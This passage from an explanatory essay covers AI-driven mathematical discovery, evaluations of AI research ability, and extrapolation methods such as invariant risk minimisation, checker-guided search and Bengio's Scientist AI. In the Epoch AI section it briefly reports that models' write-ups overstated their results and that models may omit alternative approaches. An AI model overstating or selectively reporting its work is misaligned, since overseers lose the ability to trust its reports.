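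None of this affects whether the proof is correct. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone can mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the computer verifies the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities ruled this out, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. When the proof came out, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

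### Which part of the system made the discovery

These results refute the claim that AI has no mechanism for going well beyond its data, unless the claim only means that AI recombines what it has seen. Felin and Sako say that AI recombines known data and patterns, and Gasarch joked that it was "merely combining known ideas". But Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms. Most proofs that people write in Lean rest on the same axioms, so in that sense nearly all of mathematics is recombination.

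Their description fits Claude's forecasting better. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and considered anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also did badly, still expecting a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement. A system can evidently produce a result that neither it nor anyone else would have predicted from past progress.

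A proof found with AI comes from a whole system, which can include a trained model, software that searches through many attempts, a proof checker and a person. One success doesn't show how much each part contributed, but comparing several helps.

| Result | Help from people | Role of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros on the line, August | The problem and encouragement | Formal version written after Claude had found its result |
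| OpenAI's release, October | Mostly a single prompt per result | Certificates for some results |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Months of expert guidance | The whole proof released in Lean |

Marcus argues that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. He may be right, since Claude failed in August when given little more than encouragement, though Alpöge may also have had a better model by November. But the August result shows that a model can contribute a new idea without expert steering. It also shows that a formal proof checker doesn't have to guide the search, because the Lean version came later.

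A checker can't find a long proof by testing every possible sequence of moves. If a proof has 1,000 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. These systems rely mainly on the trained model to pick out promising moves, sometimes with help from a person.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much came from better models and more computing power. Persiflage compared the proof to a book that Alpöge took off the shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book, but withdrew the wording in a footnote because it made Alpöge's part sound too passive. The comparison also understates the model's contribution, because finding the right book in such a library is the whole difficulty.

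### How many attempts failed

A list of successes doesn't show how often a system fails. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presents a "selection" of results on problems that had seen no progress for at least ten years. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems.

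The success rate and the cost per success both depend on the missing number. If the ten successes came from 20 attempts, the system solves half of the problems it tries, at up to $4,000 per success. If they came from 1,000, it solves 1%, at up to $200,000 per success. In effect, OpenAI reported a pass@k score without reporting k or the number of problems.

One correct proof is enough to show that a system can reach something new, even if it took a million attempts. The number of failures matters for predicting how the system will do on the next problem, and for judging how much its success depended on the model proposing good ideas rather than many ideas.

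### Inventing a training method

AI systems have been much less successful at inventing methods for AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

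This design avoids some of the problems with the mathematical record because Epoch AI chose the task in advance, reported the failures, and knew what a good answer looked like. But the design covers only one task, and the result doesn't show how the models would do with more attempts or if they had to find a different method.

Two newer models had learned about the human method in training. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. As with the Tower of Hanoi, part of the difficulty was probably in making the method work rather than in thinking of it.

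Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that running experiments and drawing sound conclusions from them are separate abilities.

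Epoch AI also tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. When people graded the work against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

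Relying on a first attempt is similar to hiding a tie. When a research question allows several reasonable approaches, a model that takes the first one doesn't test whether another is better, and its report may not mention that there were others. This does less damage in mathematics, where someone can usually detect that a proof doesn't work, than in fields where a mediocre method still produces a result.

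### Models with a historical cut-off

A more controlled test of discovery is to train a model only on text from before a certain year and see whether it can reach something that people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could produce general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

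*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. One test used computer programming, which the training text could not have covered. The researchers showed the model a few short Python programs and asked it to write others. It did far worse than similar models trained on web text, and its correct programs were either very simple or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, it was given a program that encoded messages by rotating letters through the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

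That is a small step, but the model had to infer that decoding reverses encoding, and its training data contained no computer programs. However, the test mainly measures how well a model learns from examples in the prompt. It doesn't show whether the model could have invented programming, let alone relativity.

Failure in such a test would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1931 than exists on the web today, so a historical model is generally weaker than a modern one and might fail to rediscover relativity because it can't do the mathematics. Success could also mislead, because later text can slip into the collection through modern introductions to old books or wrongly dated documents. The question can also give away part of the answer. Asking whether gravity bends light reveals where to look, and working that out was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

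Epoch AI's invention test works on the same principle but has a much more recent cut-off, so it can use strong models. However, the discovery must also be recent, and few recent discoveries are as far from earlier knowledge as relativity was in 1915.

### Does automatic checking explain the gap?

Marcus attributes the success in mathematics largely to formal verification. Checking probably does help, because reinforcement learning usually relies on it and a model that can test its own steps can discard bad ones before the rest of the argument depends on them.

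But the ability to score a result automatically can't be the whole explanation. In Epoch AI's test, the models could run experiments and measure how well each training method worked, yet they invented little. And some of OpenAI's mathematical results came without a Lean certificate. If checking matters, it may have mattered mostly during the models' training, or the kind of checking may matter more than whether there is any.

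A proof checker checks exactly whether each step is valid. Once it has accepted a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), a system can keep that lemma and work on the next. An experiment on a training method is slower and usually gives a noisy score for the method as a whole. Suppose a new method improves the score by 1 point, but scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of 2 points. Measuring the improvement with a standard error of half a point takes about 32 runs each of the old and new methods. Even then, the score doesn't show which part of the new method helped.

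Choices about what to work on are even harder to check. A famous conjecture has a precise statement and centuries of evidence that it matters. But much of Epoch AI's own work involves deciding which question to ask or which finding to emphasise, and no program can reliably grade those decisions.

Selection could also make the gap look larger than it is. AI companies decide which mathematical results to publish, while Epoch AI published its models' failures. If a company tried 1,000 ideas for training methods and announced the best ten, AI might look inventive there too. But selection can't account for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that people had for decades named that problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so it wasn't picked afterwards because it happened to be easy for a machine.

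eWeek proposes a test that would remove the selection, in which a company commits to a list of open problems beforehand and counts every failure. Adding research problems with noisy scores to the same list, and giving the same models the same budget for each, would help to separate the effect of exact checking from the effect of choosing what to publish.

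## Trials of methods meant to reason beyond the data

When several rules fit the data equally well, the data alone can't show which one is right. Each method people have invented to help models extrapolate therefore has to add something, such as a comparison between several data sets, a program that checks answers, or a preference for simple theories.

### Training for causal invariance

In the river example, rain predicted the river's level in the same way in every setting, while the best multiplier for the gauge changed from one setting to the next. Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method on this difference, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). It keeps the data from each setting separate and minimises

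total loss over all settings + λ × penalty,

where λ is a number that the researcher chooses. To compute the penalty, the software works out how fast the loss in each setting would change if one multiplied every output by a number slightly different from 1. It squares these rates and adds them up. The penalty is zero only if no setting gives a reason to scale the outputs up or down.

For the river, any rule of the form a × rain + b × gauge has a rate of 2(σ²A + b²) in a setting with variance σ², where A = a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b. With data from σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, both rates are zero only if A and b are both zero, which leaves a = 1 or a = 0. Setting a = 1 gives the rain rule, while a = 0 gives a rule that always predicts the average level and has a higher loss. Two settings are therefore enough to rule out the gauge. With only one, the ordinary best-fitting rule, which relies mostly on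 the gauge, would also have a penalty of zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits. The task was to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that relied only on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

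| Training method | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

This is a clear success on a problem that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to have the structure IRM assumes. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods also help with more realistic images. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, using ordinary training and eight special methods. They trained each network on all but one of a collection's domains and tested it on the one left out.

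Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best special method 67.2%. Ordinary training did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images.

They also found a problem with how researchers choose settings such as λ. Researchers normally try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data, but nobody has held-out data from a domain that is really new. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains. When they used data from the test domain instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. (These are averages over three choices of test domain, so they are not comparable with the table.) IRM could find a better rule, but the training data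 didn't show which settings would find it, just as it didn't show which explanation was right.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was invented to keep models from failing when test data differ from training data. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that it can still fail badly unless the two are similar enough.

Later results are much the same. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for a newer method, SAGM. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested special training objectives on phone-sensor data and found none significantly better than ordinary training overall.

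Broader data helped far more. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% on PACS for a simple classifier trained in the ordinary way on top of CLIP, a model that had already learned from a huge collection of captioned web images. Those images very likely included many cartoons and sketches, so the gain may come mostly from making the test styles familiar. That would give users what they want, but it would not be extrapolation to a new style.

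### Search with a checker

Another approach gets new information while the system works. It needs a program that can test proposed answers:

1. A model proposes many candidates.
2. The checker tests each one.
3. The software keeps the best candidates and either gives them back to the model to improve or trains the model on them.
4. The cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Thomas Hubert and colleagues, 2025), uses this method to prove theorems. A network takes an unfinished proof in Lean and generates possible next steps, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the software searches through the rest. Each finished proof becomes training data. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variations of each one and trains on those. People translated the six problems of the 2024 International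 Mathematical Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, though this took days of computing.

Evolutionary program search applies the same cycle to computer programs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system from 2024 that solved coloured-grid puzzles from the first ARC test. A language model wrote Python functions meant to turn the first grid of each example pair into the second. The software ran every function on the pairs, scored the results, and returned the best functions to the model to revise. The system solved 53.6% of the puzzles, at about $29 each.

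A search like this can produce a program unlike anything in the training data, even if the model only makes changes that it makes fairly often. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of improving a program, and a solution needs ten successive improvements. The chance of making all ten at once is 10⁻²⁰. But if the software keeps every improvement, the search needs only about 1,000 revisions on average.

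The calculation assumes that each improvement raises the score. If the score stays at zero until all ten are in place, the search has no basis for keeping any of the first nine. Sun and colleagues' model had the same problem with Manufactoria puzzles until the researchers gave it partial credit.

Many subjects have no inexpensive way to check a proposed answer. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where testing a candidate costs almost nothing, with biology, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A system that can test 20 candidates a year instead of millions depends much more on the quality of its proposals.

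A checker can also be too weak to settle on one answer. Two programs can fit every example in an ARC puzzle but disagree on the test grid, as with Ma and Anand's uninformative grids. The first two ARC tests partly allow for this by accepting two answers per test grid, so a system can submit both candidates. However, the score doesn't depend on whether the system knew they were tied.

### Training on the new puzzle

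A puzzle's own examples can also serve as training data. Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before anyone uses it. In test-time training, the software changes them again for each new problem. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC competition, calls this a dominant approach among entries based on language models. For a puzzle with three example pairs, it can work like this:

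1. Hide one pair's output and treat the other two pairs as the examples. Doing this for each pair gives three small practice puzzles.
2. Make more practice puzzles by rotating or reflecting all the grids in the same way, or by swapping colours throughout.
3. Train a temporary copy of the model on the practice puzzles.
4. Use the copy to answer the real question, then discard it.

With four rotations, each with or without a reflection, the three practice puzzles become 24 before any colours change. The extra examples rest on the designer's assumption that when a puzzle is rotated, its rule rotates with it. This is true of ARC puzzles but not, for example, of handwriting, where a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The method uses symmetry more loosely than building it into the model would.

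*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that scores in the ARC competition rose from roughly 20–30%, with searches through a fixed library of operations, to above 40%, with networks trained on ARC puzzles beforehand and then again on the test puzzles. These were different systems, so the second round of training can't explain the whole gain. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) made a more direct comparison and found that test-time training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of models with only the usual fine-tuning. Its best network, with 8 billion parameters, solved 53% of a public set of puzzles.

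This method requires a separate training run for every puzzle. The training can also reinforce a wrong rule that fits all the examples, because that rule will fit the rotated and recoloured copies too. The leading models of 2026 adapt with less computation. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed the ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping its notes and reasoning from one move to the next.

### Combining networks with programs

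Marcus and others have long recommended hybrids, also called neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules or programs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training* reports that combining its network's answers with those of a system that writes a program for each puzzle raised the share solved from 53% to 61.9%, about the average person's score.

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Wen-Ding Li and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to draw the output grid directly. Each network solved puzzles that the other missed, because the programs were better at exact calculations and at combining several ideas, while the direct answers were better when the rule depended on a vague visual impression.

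Later systems mixed the two approaches in other ways. One kept a library of programs from puzzles it had solved so that it could reuse their parts. The successor to the evolutionary search evolved plain English instructions for a language model to follow, instead of Python programs.

| System | Share of ARC-AGI-1 solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving Python programs, 2024 | 53.6% | $29 |
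| Evolving English instructions, 2025 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Library of reusable programs | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Search with several models | 94.5% | $11.40 |

The first three rows come from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* and the last from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The systems used different language models, so better models probably explain much of the improvement. The 2024 search used Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, and its successor used Grok-4. The success of the English instructions also suggests that the rules in a hybrid don't have to be formal if the model following them is good enough.

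*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that an elaborate search solved 72.9% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% at $15.72. Part of the extra cost was waste, since rate limits and server errors caused 84% of the system's requests to GPT-5.2 to fail in a run on public puzzles.

AlphaProof and the other systems that pair a language model with Lean are also hybrids, and their results are far more impressive than any ARC score. In all these cases a person chose the symbolic part, whether Lean, Python or a list of allowed rotations. The evidence is stronger for giving networks good tools than for any particular way of building rules into the network.

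### Predicting in an abstract representation

A world model predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to an action, so that software can compare plans before carrying one out. Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that such a model should not try to predict every pixel of a future image. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a car driving past doesn't need to know. LeCun proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compact description of the future instead:

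1. An encoder turns the current image into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor takes these numbers and a possible action, and estimates the numbers for the next image.
3. Training compares the estimate with the numbers that the encoder gives for the real next image, and reduces the squared difference.

If the encoder gave every image the same numbers, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so training needs another term that keeps the numbers for different images apart. To plan, the software tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the numbers for an image of the goal.

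The approach is fast. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, reports that V-JEPA 2, a large model from Meta, takes about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a model that generates pixels takes about four minutes. According to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), after learning from a modest amount of robot data, V-JEPA 2 could plan how to handle objects in tasks it had not been trained on. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec, LeCun and colleagues trained a model with only 15 million parameters on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and did about as well on a range of simulated control tasks.

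None of these figures measures extrapolation. A direct test would train a model on light objects and then have it plan with heavy ones. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the planning results of earlier JEPA models as promising but limited. In a more relevant test, Maes and colleagues showed their model physically implausible events, which it reliably detected. A model that can detect when its predictions have gone wrong could at least warn a user.

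The abstract representation also risks leaving out details that matter outside the training data. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses the design of LeWorldModel, explains that the encoder keeps only what affects the next state. But the encoder learns what affects the next state only from the training data. If all the floors in that data were dry, it may discard the shine that would reveal a wet one.

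Ties are a problem too, because squared error leads the predictor to average the descriptions of the possible futures. LeCun's 2022 proposal included an extra input that could take a different value for each possible future. However, *From Generation to Simulation* found that a JEPA model that represents several futures had been tested only in theory and on toy problems.

### Weighing every theory that fits

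In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would address both weaknesses. It would keep all the plausible explanations of the data, instead of settling on one, and let each contribute to the answer. Their main motive is safety. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, they want the system to report a real chance of harm instead of picking an explanation arbitrarily.

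The method is Bayesian. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

probability of the data if the theory is true × 2^(−length of the theory in bits).

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, suppose that the doubling rule takes 10 bits to write down and the rule of adding 1, then 2, then 3 takes 12. Both fit the data perfectly, but doubling gets four times the weight because it is two bits shorter. The system would give 8 a probability of 80% and 7 a probability of 20%. It would never output 7.8, because it averages probabilities rather than answers. If the two rules were equally long, the answers would tie at 50% each.

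This could also help with extrapolation. Rival theories mostly agree near the data and disagree further away, so the probabilities would spread out far from the data. The system could not exceed the limit that Aguilar and colleagues proved, because it still could not determine which theory was right, but it could report that uncertainty.

The preference for short theories strongly affects how often the method would report a tie. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so a rule 20 bits longer than its rival gets about a millionth of the rival's weight. Two rules that fit equally well will therefore look tied only if they are almost equal in length. This is worrying because, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, a shortcut, such as identifying cows by the grass around them, is often simpler than the real explanation. A theory's length also depends on the language used to write it, and Bengio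 and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose that language is an important question.

### Sampling theories instead of listing them

The most common objection is that there are too many theories to weigh. Even if a theory is only a loop-free diagram of which variables directly cause which others, five variables allow 29,281 theories, and 20 allow more than 10⁷². *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* agrees that listing every theory is intractable.

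But the system doesn't need to list every theory if it can draw theories at random in proportion to their weights, though making those draws is difficult. With 400 independent draws, the standard error of any probability it estimates is at most 2.5 percentage points, however many theories exist.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to do this. It builds a theory one piece at a time. Suppose there are three theories, with weights 5, 4 and 1, and the last two begin with the same piece. The network should choose that piece half the time, since 4 + 1 is half the total weight of 10. It should then complete the theory of weight 4 in 80% of cases and the other in 20%. This produces the three theories 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, in proportion to their weights.

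Training a GFlowNet doesn't require computing the total weight in advance. The weight is like water that flows from the starting point through the partial theories to the finished ones, and training adjusts the network until the flow into each partial theory matches the flow out of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to concentrate on the theory with the highest weight, whereas a GFlowNet gets the lowest loss when it produces every theory at a rate proportional to its weight.

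GFlowNets have worked on small problems. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) compares a trained GFlowNet with exact calculations on causal diagrams and finds that the probabilities it assigns to possible links are close to the correct ones. This is the best evidence that the method can represent a tie between explanations. But Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have tried such samplers only on short theories in particular subjects. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, identifies exploring the possibilities efficiently as the main open problem.

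Exploration matters because a network can't give the right weight to a theory it has never come across. If the sampler misses a whole family of good theories, all its draws will agree, and the system will still be confidently wrong.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that their guarantees of accuracy hold only with enough data and computation. Until the system has enough of both, they say, it should leave wide safety margins and decline to answer when its uncertainty is large. This is reasonable for errors whose size the system can estimate, but less convincing for errors caused by theories it has missed, because it will probably underestimate its uncertainty as well.

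Their newer design has two main parts. A Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An Explainer can suggest further statements that bear on the question, which the system then averages over and can also show to the user. Showing them is important for expressing indecision, because a probability of 50% alone could mean either a fair coin or two rival theories that contradict each other.

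The training data would also present most text as a claim that somebody made, and only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts. This might stop the system from treating a common opinion as true. But Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step without giving an algorithm, and sorting the world's text this way could be one of the hardest parts of the project.

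LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in 2025 to build Scientist AI, announced in July 2026 that Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating its core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The research on LawZero's website does not include a trained Scientist AI, so no published trial has tested whether the full system extrapolates better or expresses ties more reliably than an ordinary model.

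A first trial could be small. Researchers could train the system on data that two known rules fit equally well, then test it on inputs where the rules disagree. They would also have to check that the system finds both rules without a hint, because finding them is the hardest part of the problem.
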